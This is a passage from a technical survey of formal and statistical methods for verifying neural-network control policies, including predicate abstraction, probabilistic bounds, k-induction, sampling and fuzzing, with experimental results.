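In 2022, Vinzent and colleagues still chose the predicates by hand. A year later, Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, automated this with counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a technique from software verification:

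1. Start with no predicates, so that all states are in one group.
2. Search for an abstract path from the start condition to failure. If there is none, report "safe".
3. Otherwise, check whether a real run can follow the same sequence of moves. If the check finds one, report "unsafe".
4. If not, add predicates that separate the states the abstraction confused, and return to step 2.

A path can be spurious because no run of the system can make those moves and end in a fail state. Checking this doesn't involve the network. A path can also be spurious if the system allows such a run, but the policy would choose a different action at some point. To check this, the tool picks one such run and evaluates the network on each of its states.

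Both cases occur in the robot example. To keep it short, suppose the tool searches for states where p > b, from which the robot can't get back to the charger. These include all the fail states, so ruling them out also rules out failure. The robot starts at (0,9), and the predicates so far are p = 0 and p > b.

The search finds a path in which the robot leaves the charger and then moves right once into p > b. The abstraction allows this path because the policy does make such a move from states like (7,8). But the system's transitions make the path spurious, since the same moves from (0,9) lead to (2,7), where the robot has plenty of charge.

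To rule it out, the tool works backwards from p > b. A move to the right ends with p > b exactly when p + 1 > b − 1 before the move, which simplifies to b − p < 2. This condition is called the weakest precondition. Adding it as a predicate separates (1,8) from (7,8). The next two rounds repeat this step, adding b − p < 4 and then b − p < 6.

Now the search finds a path on which the robot leaves the charger and moves right four more times. The system allows this run, which goes through (1,8), (2,7), (3,6) and (4,5) to (5,4), where p > b. But the policy turns left at (4,5), so the path is spurious because of the policy. The abstraction allowed the last move because (4,5) is in the same group as (5,6), where the policy does go right. The solver found (5,6) as proof that the transition exists, so (5,6) is called the witness.

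Ideally, the new predicate would describe exactly where the policy changes its action, but that boundary can be very complicated for a network, so witness splitting only separates the two states. For each variable in which they differ, it adds a comparison with the witness's value, here p < 5 and b < 6. The tool then works backwards along the path as before, which adds p < 4, b < 7 and so on. For the robot, b < 6 happens to be the condition for turning back. The next search finds no path to p > b, so the tool reports that the policy is safe.

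This was partly luck, because the solver could also have returned (7,8) as the witness. The split would then have been at p < 7 and b < 8, which leaves a path through (5,6), and the tool would have needed at least one more round.

The proof also saved nothing over listing the states, because the final abstraction has nine reachable abstract states, as many as there are real states reachable from (0,9). The four predicates chosen by hand needed only four abstract states, because p + b ≤ 10 describes a whole trip at once. Witness splitting only compares single variables with fixed values, so it can't find a predicate like that.

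### What the experiments showed

The experiments used small networks with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each, and gave each run 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. The main problems were:

- Blocksworld, where a policy restacks four, six or eight blocks and fails if too many are on the table.
- The 8-puzzle, where it slides eight tiles around a three-by-three frame and fails if a certain tile enters a certain position.
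- Transport, where a truck delivers packages and fails if it crosses a bridge with more than one on board.

In Blocksworld and the 8-puzzle, any move can fail, and when one does, a counter raises the cost of moving that block or tile. Some policies account for these costs. Moves failed with some probability during training, but the verifier assumed the worst case. A 2026 extension by Vinzent and colleagues uses the probabilities instead.

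The 2022 experiments, which used predicates chosen by hand, showed that too few predicates make each query slow, because it covers a large set of network inputs, while too many make the number of abstract states grow very quickly. The best results in Blocksworld came from tracking everything except the cost counters, which was enough to prove the policies safe from every start state. On the 8-puzzle, the same choice was enough to prove safety from 4,839 of 4,900 abstract start states.

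Listing the reachable states used up the memory on all three problems, even with six blocks and only 202 start states. Bounded model checking never got past seven steps. With enough predicates, verifying a policy could be faster than verifying the same system without one, because the policy reaches fewer states.

The next table shows the results for 2023, when the tool found its own predicates by witness splitting. The columns give the number of neurons per hidden layer.

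| Problem | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | safe, 9 s | safe, 13 s | safe, 82 s |
| 6 blocks | safe, 4 min | safe, 5 min | safe, 1.6 h |
| 8 blocks | safe, 8.1 h | no result | no result |
| 8-puzzle | fails, 5 min | safe, 11.1 h | safe, 11.7 h |
| 4 blocks, with costs | safe, 6 min | safe, 10 min | safe, 7.0 h |
| 6 blocks, with costs | safe, 40 min | safe, 22 min | no result |
| 8 blocks, with costs | fails, 3 min | no result | no result |
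| 8-puzzle, with costs | fails, 2.2 h | no result | no result |
| Transport | fails, 1 s | fails, 1 min | fails, 1 s |

Of the 27 policies, the tool proved 14 safe and found failures in six. It ran out of time on the other seven. Size alone doesn't determine how long the tool needs. The two 64-neuron policies for four blocks are for the same task, but the tool needed about 300 times as long for the one that takes costs into account.

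Vinzent and colleagues compared their tool with six methods in nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker, after translating the networks into its input language. Five of the six can prove safety in principle, but none proved any policy safe within 12 hours. At least one nuXmv method found failures 10 to 20 times faster than their tool on three of the six failing policies, while their tool was at least ten times faster on the three Transport policies. All six failures took at most four steps, so the experiments give little evidence of how well any of these tools finds failures that take many steps.

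The tool first explores the abstract states that agree with the fail condition on the most predicates. Without this search rule, it solved seven fewer cases. An alternative to witness splitting takes the state where the policy deviates and separates it from all other states, not just from the witness. This was often faster on easy problems but solved 17 cases instead of 20.

These results show that proofs over whole runs are possible even when there are too many states to list. But the networks are tiny, with at most 128 ReLUs, and the same group trained the policies and built the tool. The method also needs the network's weights and a formal model of the task, as Mazouni and colleagues point out, so it can't verify a policy that is only available as a service.

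### When a policy is safe because it gets stuck

In many tasks, some actions are impossible in some states. For example, an arm can't pick up a block that has another on top. A network scores every action, so it may choose an impossible one. In the experiments above, the run ended when this happened, and a run that ends without reaching a fail state counts as safe.

Developers often add a filter so that the policy picks the highest-scoring action among those possible in the current state. *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent and Hoffmann, 2024) extended the method to policies with this filter, which makes the query harder. An unfiltered policy chooses the action "right" when "right" scores higher than every other action. With the filter, each other action must either score lower or be impossible in that state, and the solver has to consider both cases.

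The size of the encoding depends on how the tool expresses that an action is impossible. Suppose an action has n versions, each with m requirements. The action is impossible only if every version has at least one unmet requirement. Listing every way this can happen gives mⁿ combinations, whereas writing a separate constraint for each version gives n constraints with about m options each.

With the straightforward encoding, verifying the smallest four-block policy took 8,550 seconds, and most of the larger problems never finished. Several simplifications cut the time to 17 seconds with the filter, compared with 5 seconds without it. The tool settled 18 of the 27 cases with the filter and 19 without it.

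The filter also changed some of the results. The 32-neuron policy for the 8-puzzle without costs is safe if it is allowed to get stuck, but fails with the filter. The 64-neuron policy also fails with the filter, although the 2023 experiments had proved it safe. These were the only two policies proved safe for the 8-puzzle, and both proofs apparently depended on the policy getting stuck. The original proofs were correct, but their definition of safety let a policy stay safe by stopping. Training had not used the filter, so a policy trained with it might do better.

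### Why the loop must end, and what that is worth

Vinzent and colleagues proved that refinement always ends with the right answer, given enough time and memory. Each round separates at least two real states that were in the same group, so the number of groups grows every round. That number can't exceed the number of states, which is finite.

This holds even though the check in step 3 is incomplete. The tool tests only one run for each abstract path, so it may label a path spurious when a run from another start state would fail. The new predicates then separate the tested run from the others, which later rounds can test. On Transport, the 32-neuron policy needed 22 rounds, and the policy was the cause in 20 of them, probably because the tool was still searching for the right start state.

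For the 100-state robot, the argument gives a limit of 99 rounds. For a system with 10¹⁴⁸ states, the limit is about 10¹⁴⁸ rounds, which is too high to give any practical assurance. If the tool came close to such a limit, nearly every group would contain a single state, and the tool would again be listing states one by one, but with a solver query for each possible transition.

The experiments show signs of this. Vinzent and Hoffmann's *Neural Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, an earlier version of the 2023 work, compared the final predicates with the full set needed to distinguish every value of every variable. The four-block proofs used 10% to 16% of that set, the eight-block proof 44%, and the two 8-puzzle proofs 90% and 93%. The 93% proof finished about 15 minutes before the time limit.

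Whether a proof finishes in time can also depend on which witnesses the solver happens to return. In *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to choose better splits by using only the variables that affect the network's decision near the witness. They ran each variant ten times with different random seeds on 18 policies. No variant was consistently best, and on half of the policies random splits took about as long as the best method.

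The original method's running time also varied widely between seeds. On the 64-neuron policy for four blocks with costs, which it proved safe in seven hours (see the table above), its ten runs averaged about 69,000 seconds, with each timeout counted as 24 hours. At least six of those runs must therefore have hit the 12-hour limit.

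## How is a bound on the probability of failure proved?

When chance affects the outcome, every policy worth using often has some probability of failing. If the battery robot's moves can slip, no state away from the charger is completely safe. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in aircraft collision avoidance. (This is Sydney Katz, not the Katz who led the work on *Reluplex*.) In the paper's model, an aircraft told to climb or descend accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time. The probability of this happening 40 seconds in a row is about 10⁻²⁸, but if it led to a collision, the system would still count as unsafe in a yes-or-no analysis. A more useful claim is that the probability of failure stays below some limit.

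### The quantity to bound

Checking the reachable states one by one gives the probability of failure, but only when there are few enough states to list. The 2026 extension of policy predicate abstraction by Vinzent and colleagues proves bounds without listing them. It bounds the quantity

p_max = max Pr(a run from s reaches a fail state when A settles the open choices),

where the maximum is over all start states s and all adversaries A. An adversary is a rule that picks what happens wherever the model lists several possibilities without probabilities. Chance decides everything else. The policy meets a limit u if p_max is at most u, for runs of any length.

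Suppose the robot slips with probability 0.1, may start at (1,1) or (2,2), and ends its run when it reaches the charger. The earlier equations give a failure probability of 0.1 from (1,1) and 0.19 from (2,2), so p_max is 0.19. The average over the two start states is 0.145, which understates the risk from (2,2).

Now suppose the floor may be wet at any step, a wet floor raises the chance of a slip to 0.2, and nobody knows how often it is wet. The adversary makes it wet at every step, so p_max rises to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. A purely worst-case analysis would also let the adversary choose when slips happen, and the answer would be 1.

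### Why the first estimate is too high

The tool groups states by predicates, as in the yes-or-no version. A transition now leads from one group to several, with a probability for each, so the solver has to handle all outcomes of an action in one query. In the experiments this took only slightly longer, presumably because most actions have few outcomes.

The tool then computes the highest probability of failure in the abstraction. The adversary is stronger there than in the real system, because at every step it can also choose which real state in the group the policy acts from. It can always reproduce the real system's behavior, so the computed probability is never below p_max, but it may be far above.

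Suppose the robot starts at (2,2), the predicates are p = 0, b ≥ 6 and p ≤ b, and failure again means p > b. The robot starts in the group "away from the charger, b ≤ 5, p ≤ b". This group also contains (3,3), from which a successful move leads to (2,2), back in the group, and a slip leads to failure. Although the real robot has only two moves to make, the adversary can use this transition repeatedly in the abstraction, with a 0.1 chance of failure each time, so failure there is certain and the upper bound is 1.

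Adding the predicates p ≤ 1 and p ≤ 2 gives positions 1 and 2 their own groups. The adversary can no longer repeat the risky move, and the most it can achieve is a 0.1 chance of failure at each of the two positions. The upper bound falls to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, which is exact.

### When a set of failing paths is real

If the upper bound is within the limit, the policy meets the limit and the tool stops. Otherwise the tool has to check whether the policy's actual probability of failure exceeds the limit. In the yes-or-no version, one real path to failure was enough to show that the policy was unsafe. Here a counterexample is a set of paths whose probabilities add up to more than the limit, because a single path may be too unlikely to exceed it. For example, from (2,2), the robot fails if its first move slips (probability 0.1), or if the first succeeds and the second slips (0.09). Neither path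 alone exceeds a limit of 0.15, but their combined probability of 0.19 does.

The tool collects failing paths from the abstraction, starting with the most probable. Some may be spurious for the reasons given in the previous section. If a path is spurious, the tool adds predicates as described there.

A set of paths can also be spurious when every path in it is possible. Suppose a cart carries one box, on its left or its right side, and the abstraction doesn't record which. The first bump tilts the cart left with probability 0.2, right with probability 0.2, and otherwise leaves it level. At the next bump, the box falls off if the cart is tilting toward it. The abstraction has two failing paths:

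- The cart tilts left and drops a box on its left, with probability 0.2.
- The cart tilts right and drops a box on its right, with probability 0.2.

Each can happen, and their probabilities add up to 0.4, which exceeds a limit of 0.3. But they require different start states. Whichever side the box is on, the probability of losing it is only 0.2, so the cart meets the limit.

*Probabilistic CEGAR* (Hermanns, Wachter and Zhang, 2008) dealt with this problem for systems without a learned policy, using counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR). The tool works backwards along each path to find the start states that allow it, and weights the path by its probability. A solver then looks for the start state whose paths have the greatest total weight. For the cart, that total is 0.2.

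This doesn't always settle the question, because there may be infinitely many failing paths and the tool has collected only some of them. Suppose the limit is 0.3, the collected paths add up to 0.4, and no start state allows more than 0.2 of that. If the failure probability in the abstraction is 0.45, the missing paths can add at most 0.05. The total is then at most 0.25, so the counterexample is spurious. If the failure probability in the abstraction is 0.6, the missing paths could bring the total to 0.4, above the limit, so the tool has to collect more.

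With a learned policy, the solver would have to maximise the weight and reason about the network at the same time, which few solvers can do. Vinzent and colleagues therefore find the best start state without the network. They then check whether the policy would follow each path that this start state allows, and finally whether it would follow all of them from one common start state.

If the answer is no, a different set of paths might still have broken the limit. The tool refines the abstraction anyway, which can waste a round but can't lead to a wrong verdict. To separate start states, the tool takes one start state for each conflicting path and adds comparisons between their values. For the cart, this gives a predicate for which side the box is on, and the upper bound drops from 0.4 to 0.2. The process is guaranteed to end for the same reason as in the yes-or-no version, and the worst-case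 number of rounds is just as impractical.

The 2008 experiments show how much the method can shrink a model when no neural network is involved. In a model of a wireless network protocol, raising the maximum of a retry counter from five to six increased the full model from 5.2 million states to 12.6 million. The abstraction had about 34,000 states in both cases, because the experiment bounded the probability that the counter reached three and higher values made no difference. Hermanns and colleagues could guarantee only upper bounds in general, but in every finite case study these matched the exact values from PRISM, an established model checker.

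### Tightening the bounds from both sides

A set of paths that the policy really follows from one start state also gives a lower bound on p_max, namely the sum of their probabilities. Vinzent and colleagues use this to search for p_max without choosing a limit in advance:

1. Start with bounds of 0 and 1 and a limit of 0.
2. Compute the failure probability in the abstraction. If it is below the current upper bound, it becomes the new one.
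3. If the upper bound is within the limit, lower the limit in steps of 0.05 until it no longer is.
4. Look for a real set of paths that breaks the limit. If there is one, raise the lower bound to its probability, raise the limit in steps of 0.05 until it is no longer broken, and look again.
5. If the set turns out to be spurious, add predicates and return to step 2.

The search ends when the two bounds are at most 0.05 apart. If time runs out first, both are still valid.

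Testing a single limit directly can be faster than running the full search. For one four-block policy, the tool proved a limit of 0.5 in 399 seconds, while the full search took 1,145 seconds. For a harder four-block policy, the tool failed to prove the same limit directly in 12 hours but proved it after 34 minutes of the full search, presumably because testing lower limits first had produced better predicates.

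### What the experiments showed

The experiments used new versions of Blocksworld, the 8-puzzle and Transport in which random events can cause failure. Blocks may drop onto the table, tiles may slide into a forbidden position, and the truck may drop a package when it loads more than one. The results therefore cannot be compared with the earlier yes-or-no proofs. Each of the 32 runs had 12 hours and 4 GB of memory.

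The table shows the Blocksworld policies that ignore move costs and have no filter against impossible actions.

| Blocks | Neurons per layer | Bounds on p_max | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.37 to 0.41 | 18 s |
| 4 | 32 | 0.25 to 0.27 | 33 s |
| 4 | 64 | 0.17 to 0.19 | 7,553 s |
| 6 | 16 | 0.95 to 1 | 79 s |
| 6 | 32 | 0.27 to 0.30 | 14,227 s |
| 8 | 16 | 0.95 to 1 | 454 s |
| 8 | 32 | 0.95 to 1 | 31,376 s |

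Across all problems, the search finished in 16 of the 32 cases. In ten of these, the tool proved that the policy fails with probability at least 0.95 from its worst start state. In the other six, p_max was between 0.17 and 0.41. Five of the unfinished searches had narrowed the bounds to less than 0.3 apart. The remaining 11 still had an upper bound of 1, including all four Transport cases and six of the eight 8-puzzle cases.

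The upper bound matters most for assurance, and it fell below 1 in only nine cases, all with four or six blocks. The lowest was 0.19. The method can therefore prove meaningful limits, but it has not yet shown any of these policies to be reliable. The lower bounds prove that some of the policies are bad. For the 11 without a useful upper bound, nobody can tell whether the policy or the abstraction is at fault.

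The slow step differs from case to case. For the four-block policy with 64 neurons per layer, almost all the time went into building the abstraction. In eight other cases, the tool had to collect more than 10,000 paths because each path had so little probability, and six of those searches ran out of time. Policies with the filter were especially prone to this. The tool finished on only four of the 13, and those four policies were almost certain to fail.

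Vinzent and colleagues also tried five general probabilistic model checkers, including Storm and PRISM. None can read a neural network directly, so the researchers rewrote each network as part of the system model. Three of the checkers don't allow real-valued variables, so the researchers had to round the network's values for those, which may change its decisions. Together, the checkers solved only one case, the six-block policy with 16 neurons per layer, which took Storm 180 seconds and the new tool less than 80.

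This shows that standard tools can't simply be used for the task, but it is a weak test of listing states in general. The comparison did not include COOL-MC, which avoids the rewriting by running the network outside Storm.

### Boxes of states and random policies

Other methods bound failure probabilities in systems with continuous variables, such as angles and speeds. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, group states into boxes, where a box gives a range for each variable. They studied policies that balance a pendulum or a pole on a moving cart. The policies and the physics contain no randomness, but with probability 0.2 a fault makes the hardware execute an action twice. The method works as follows:

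1. Cut the start box into parts until the network chooses the same action throughout each part.
2. For each part, calculate a box that contains every possible next state, once with the fault and once without.
3. Repeat for the new boxes, up to a fixed number of steps.
4. Compute the highest probability of failure, letting an adversary choose the part at every step.

If the bound for a start box is too high, the program splits the box and tries again. For seven steps, the analysis took about 50 minutes and up to 225,000 abstract states on the pendulum, and about 30 minutes and up to 75,000 states on the cart. The bounds cover only those seven steps, so a pole that is still upright after the seventh may fall on the eighth.

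*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) covers policies that choose actions at random. Such a policy may choose an action with different probabilities in different states of the same box, so the abstraction stores a range for each probability. The result is an interval Markov decision process, in which the adversary may pick any probabilities that lie within the ranges and add up to 1.

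Suppose the policy turns right with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3 across a box, and turning right always leads to failure. The bound for the box is 0.3. If the program splits the box into halves where the probability ranges from 0.1 to 0.2 and from 0.2 to 0.3, the bound for the first half drops to 0.2. The method again covers only a fixed number of steps. It also gives only upper bounds, so a high bound alone doesn't show whether the policy is dangerous or the boxes are too large.

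Yang, Chen and Li (2025), in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training*, avoid the ranges by changing how the policy learns. They divide the state space into cells before training and give the network the cell instead of the exact state. The policy then has the same probabilities everywhere in a cell, so running the network once finds them. They report tighter bounds over longer runs than the previous best method, but their method requires control over training and can't verify an ordinary policy that has already been trained.

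### How likely is a collision?

Katz and colleagues applied a similar idea to networks loosely based on ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. Every second, the system issues one of nine advisories, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". The state consists of the two aircraft's relative altitude and vertical speeds, the time until they are within 500 feet of each other horizontally, and the previous advisory. A failure is a near-collision, in which the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

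The method divides the states into cells and uses a network verifier to find every advisory the network can give in each cell. For a cell c without a failure, it calculates

P(c) = max over a of Σ pᵢ · max P(c′),

where a is any advisory possible in the cell, pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, and c′ is any cell which that outcome can lead to. This overestimates the risk in two ways. It assumes the worst advisory found anywhere in the cell, and it assumes the worst next cell for each outcome separately, even if no single state could lead to all of them. Predicate abstraction avoids the latter, because one real state has to account for all outcomes of a transition.

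The remedy is again to split cells, but selectively. In a simplified version where the other aircraft always descends at 90 feet per second, the researchers first split only the cells where the network could give different advisories. They then also split cells whose possible next cells differed too much in risk. For the last row, they also split cells whose possible advisories differed too much in risk. The bound is for the worst cell 40 seconds before the aircraft come close.

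| Splitting rule | Cells | Time | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different advisories only | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| Next cells differ by over 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 s | 1.0 |
| Next cells differ by over 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| Next cells differ by over 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| Advisories also differ by over 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

Every row used the same networks, so the drop from 1.0 to 0.0268 comes entirely from a finer analysis. A uniform grid at the smallest cell size would have needed 236 million cells.

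For the full version, the analysis took about ten days on nine processor cores and gave a bound of 0.0605. In the worst cell, both aircraft are descending fast and the other one is about 660 feet below. If both start in level flight, the bound is 0.0473. Simulations gave somewhat lower probabilities with a similar pattern, which suggests the bounds are fairly tight, although simulations can't guarantee this.

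### What the model has to get right

All these proofs assume that the model of the environment is correct, but the methods need different things from it.

| Method | Source of randomness | What the model must supply | Length of run | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate abstraction | Outcomes of actions | All possible outcomes, with exact probabilities for the random ones | Unlimited | Upper and lower |
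| Boxes, 2020 | Faults in executing actions | Exact physics and fault probabilities | 7 steps | Upper |
| Boxes, 2022 | The policy's own choices | Exact physics | A fixed number of steps | Upper |
| Aircraft cells | Accelerations of both aircraft | Equations of motion and the probability of each acceleration | 40 seconds | Upper |

A yes-or-no proof needs only a list of what can happen, but a bound on probability also depends on how likely each outcome is. The robot's risk from (2,2) is 0.19 if it slips 10% of the time, but 0.36 if it slips 20% of the time. In the aircraft study, Katz and colleagues assume that the other aircraft is equally likely to accelerate upward, accelerate downward or hold its speed in any given second, whatever it did before. They describe their model of how aircraft respond as conservative, but the bound of 0.0605 is proved only for that model.

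Treating random events as independent can be a worse mistake than getting a single probability wrong. At (1,3), the robot has enough charge for three attempts at the one move it needs. If each attempt slips independently with probability 0.1, the robot fails with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. If instead every move slips when the floor is wet and none slips when it is dry, and the floor is wet 10% of the time, the robot fails with probability 0.1. Each move still slips 10% of the time, but the risk of failure is a hundred times higher. A model can represent this by including the floor's condition in the state, but only if the modeler thinks to include it.

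When the probabilities are uncertain, a model can use ranges instead of exact values. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) estimates the probabilities from data, builds an interval Markov decision process from their confidence intervals, and measures how well data from a new system fit that model. For a simulated car on a hill, it proved a safety probability of 0.9991 from some states. Wider intervals make the real system more likely to fit the model, but they weaken the bound by giving the adversary more freedom.

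## What can be established without a complete proof?

Complete methods often run out of time or memory. Weaker methods finish more often, but each leaves something open.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded check | That no run fails within k steps, or that one does | Everything after step k |
| k-induction | That no run ever fails | Everything, if the proof attempt doesn't succeed |
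| Random sampling | A limit on the failure rate, with a stated confidence | Which runs fail, and how often runs fail under other conditions |
| Directed search | That a particular run fails | Whether the policy is safe, if the search finds nothing |

### Proofs that may not go through

Bounded model checking uses a solver to check whether any run from the start condition reaches a fail state within k steps. If the solver finds such a run, the policy is unsafe. If it proves that none exists, the policy is safe for k steps. The battery robot runs out of charge on its ninth step from (6,9), so an eight-step check from there would correctly find no failure. The check leaves everything after step k unknown, and if the solver times out, the first k steps are unknown too.

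In a finite system, some k is always large enough for a full proof, because a shortest failing run never visits the same state twice. For the robot, 99 steps would be enough. But the query grows with every step, and in the Blocksworld experiments the solver never got past seven steps.

k-induction can remove the time limit with a second check:

1. No run from the start condition has a fail state among its first k states.
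2. Whenever the policy passes through k non-fail states in a row, starting from any state at all, the next state isn't a fail state either.

Together, the two checks rule out failure at any point in a run. The first failure would have to come after at least k non-fail states, and the second check excludes that.

For the robot starting at (0,9), the second check fails for every k up to 9, because from (2,9) the robot passes through nine non-fail states before running out of charge at (1,0). With k = 10, both checks succeed. The policy never fails after a visit to the charger, so a failing run only loses charge and can contain at most nine non-fail states, with charges from 9 down to 1. This proves the policy safe from (0,9) without anyone having to find an invariant.

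If the first check fails, the solver has found a real failing run. If only the second fails, the answer is unknown, because the counterexample may start in a state that the policy never reaches. At k = 9, the counterexample starts at (2,9), which the robot can't reach from (0,9). Raising k helped here, but when actions have several outcomes, the policy may circle through unreachable states for any number of steps before it fails, and then no k is large enough. Requiring the k states to all be different solves this, but k may then have to be almost as large as the number of states.

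In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) applied k-induction to a network that steers one spacecraft towards another in two dimensions. They used it for a liveness property, which requires something good to happen eventually, rather than a safety property. The property was that after some number of steps k, either the spacecraft's distance from its target or its speed has dropped by more than a fixed amount. Speed can't fall below zero, so the spacecraft can't slow down forever and must at some point move closer.

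The researchers covered positions up to 25 metres from the target along each axis. They split this area into 25 regions and split a region further whenever the solver timed out. All 71 resulting regions passed, with k between 1 and 12 and a median of 3. The fastest took 0.02 seconds and the slowest over an hour, and regions near the target were the hardest to verify.

An earlier controller, with 256 neurons in each of its two layers, had failed verification in many regions for every k that Mandal and colleagues tried. In one counterexample, the spacecraft moved steadily away from its target and turned round only after many steps, so the failed proof didn't show that the spacecraft would never arrive. In response, the researchers cut the controller's layers to 20 neurons, trained it from starting points within 5 metres instead of 150, and changed the reward for getting closer.

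Even for the new controller, the result is only that the spacecraft eventually starts to approach. The proof that it keeps approaching is left to future work. The argument also relies on the property again at later states, so it fails if the spacecraft drifts out of the checked area. A different method, which trains a mathematical certificate along with the controller, established both safety and arrival for this task.

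### What failure-free runs show

To check a policy by random sampling, a tester only has to run it many times and recognise failures. The tester doesn't need the network's weights or a formal model.

Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. As Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, set out, the probability of at least one failure in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so all n succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is at least ε, then

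(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn).

The right-hand side is at most δ when

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε.

A tester who sees no failures in ln(1/δ)/ε independent runs can claim a failure rate below ε with confidence 1 − δ. For 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so a limit of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs, and one in a million takes about 3 million. For 99% confidence, the factor is about 4.6 instead of 3. The number of runs doesn't depend on the number of states, so a system with 10¹⁴⁸ states needs no more runs than a small one for the same ε and δ.

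A 95% confidence level means that a policy with a failure rate of ε or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) describes it as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true, but that chance also depends on which policies people test. If a developer tests only policies with failure rates of ε or more, every policy that passes will have a failure rate that high.

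Some common statistical methods don't deliver the confidence they promise. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)*, call a method sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as stated, whatever that value is. They found that many tools fail this test, often because they rely on a normal approximation. With that approximation, the textbook interval around an observed failure rate f is

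f ± 1.96 · √(f(1 − f)/n).

If no run fails, f is 0 and the interval shrinks to the single point 0, even after only ten runs. Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution and also works when some runs have failed.

A sound testing method can also become unsound if the tester decides when to stop by looking at the results. Suppose a policy fails once in a thousand runs, and a tester who sees a failure starts a new batch of 3,000 runs. Each batch has a 5% chance of containing no failures, so the chance of getting such a batch within ten tries is about 40%.

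Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, face a related problem when they certify a learned drone-racing policy. Their program simulates the policy from a batch of random states inside a ball, shrinks the ball to exclude any failures, and repeats this with new states until a whole batch succeeds. They treat only the last batch as the test and leave a guarantee for the whole procedure to future work.

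### Which runs did the tester draw?

A sampled guarantee holds only for the distribution of runs that the tester drew from. In 3,000 runs from (0,9), the robot never fails. With the same policy, it fails in 65% of runs if the tester draws start states uniformly from all 100 states, and in 80% if the tester draws them from the ten full-battery states.

Without slips, the 3,000 runs from (0,9) are all identical, so they aren't really a sample either. Following a single run until a state repeats would have proved as much. Run length also matters, because a tester who stopped every run after eight steps would see no failures from (6,9).

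According to Ladkin, the formula is valid only if the inputs have the same distribution in testing as in later use, the runs are independent, and the testers notice every failure. He gives the example of software with a maintenance mode that disables its normal function and is switched on by a rare combination of inputs. Even if a customer's inputs match the test records except for that one combination, the software will fail far more often than one would expect from those records.

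The limit is an average, like the survival figure for the sepsis policy. A policy that fails in one run out of a thousand may always fail from one start state in a thousand.

Sampling takes too long to confirm very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli consider a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait over a million years on average to see a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years. A simulator may run faster than real time, but the result then applies to the simulator rather than the real system.

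### Searching for failures on purpose

A tester who wants to find failures, and not to estimate how common they are, can look where they seem likely. Software engineers call the automatic generation of many test inputs fuzzing. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, steer it with an estimate of how far each state is from failure:

1. Pick a start state at random.
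2. Let the policy act, and estimate the distance to failure for each possible outcome.
3. Continue from the closest outcome. If several tie, look further ahead until one is closest or a fail state appears.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the run fails or can't continue.

The estimate adds up how far the state's variables are from meeting each part of the fail condition. When the robot is away from its charger, the estimate equals the remaining charge, which is a poor guide. At (4,5), a successful move leads to (3,4) and a slip leads to (4,4). Both leave 4 units of charge, so they get the same estimate, although the slip is clearly worse. The search has to look five steps ahead before it finds a failing run.

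Jain and colleagues tested the method on Blocksworld, sliding-tile puzzles, a logistics problem called Beluga, and four control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. They added new problems in which a truck moves along a line, may drop packages or fail to brake, and must not drive past either end. They ran each version of the search 1,000 times per problem and compared it with a baseline that picks outcomes at random.

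The guided search found many more failing runs, especially with unlimited lookahead, which also took the most time. The exceptions were the control tasks, which have no random outcomes to steer, and Blocksworld, where no version found a failure. For the control and truck problems, the policy tested was chosen as the best performer among the unsafe ones, so these experiments show how well the search finds failures that exist.

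Other studies give a less favourable picture of guided search. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared random testing with five fuzzers, which vary the starting situation, giving each method 12 hours per task. The table gives the number of distinct crashes found by random testing and by MDPFuzz, the most successful fuzzer.

| Task | Random testing | MDPFuzz | Fuzzers that beat random testing |
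|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a weak car up a hill | 5,731 | 5,861 | 1 of 5 |
| Walking on two legs | 8,026 | 11,945 | 1 of 5 |
| Simulated city driving | 157 | 291 | 3 of 5 |

Random testing did well on the two simpler tasks because it spends no time choosing what to try next. Guidance helped more in city driving, where each test takes longer and there are far more possible situations, although results varied widely between repetitions. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) found that fuzzers beat random testing on every task except lunar landing, where failures were rarest (about 0.5% of runs) and guidance would therefore have been most useful.

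The share of tests that fail in a directed search can't be used as the policy's failure rate. In the walking task, 5.6% of one fuzzer's tests produced a distinct crash, compared with 1.8% of random tests of the same policy.

### Was the failure avoidable?

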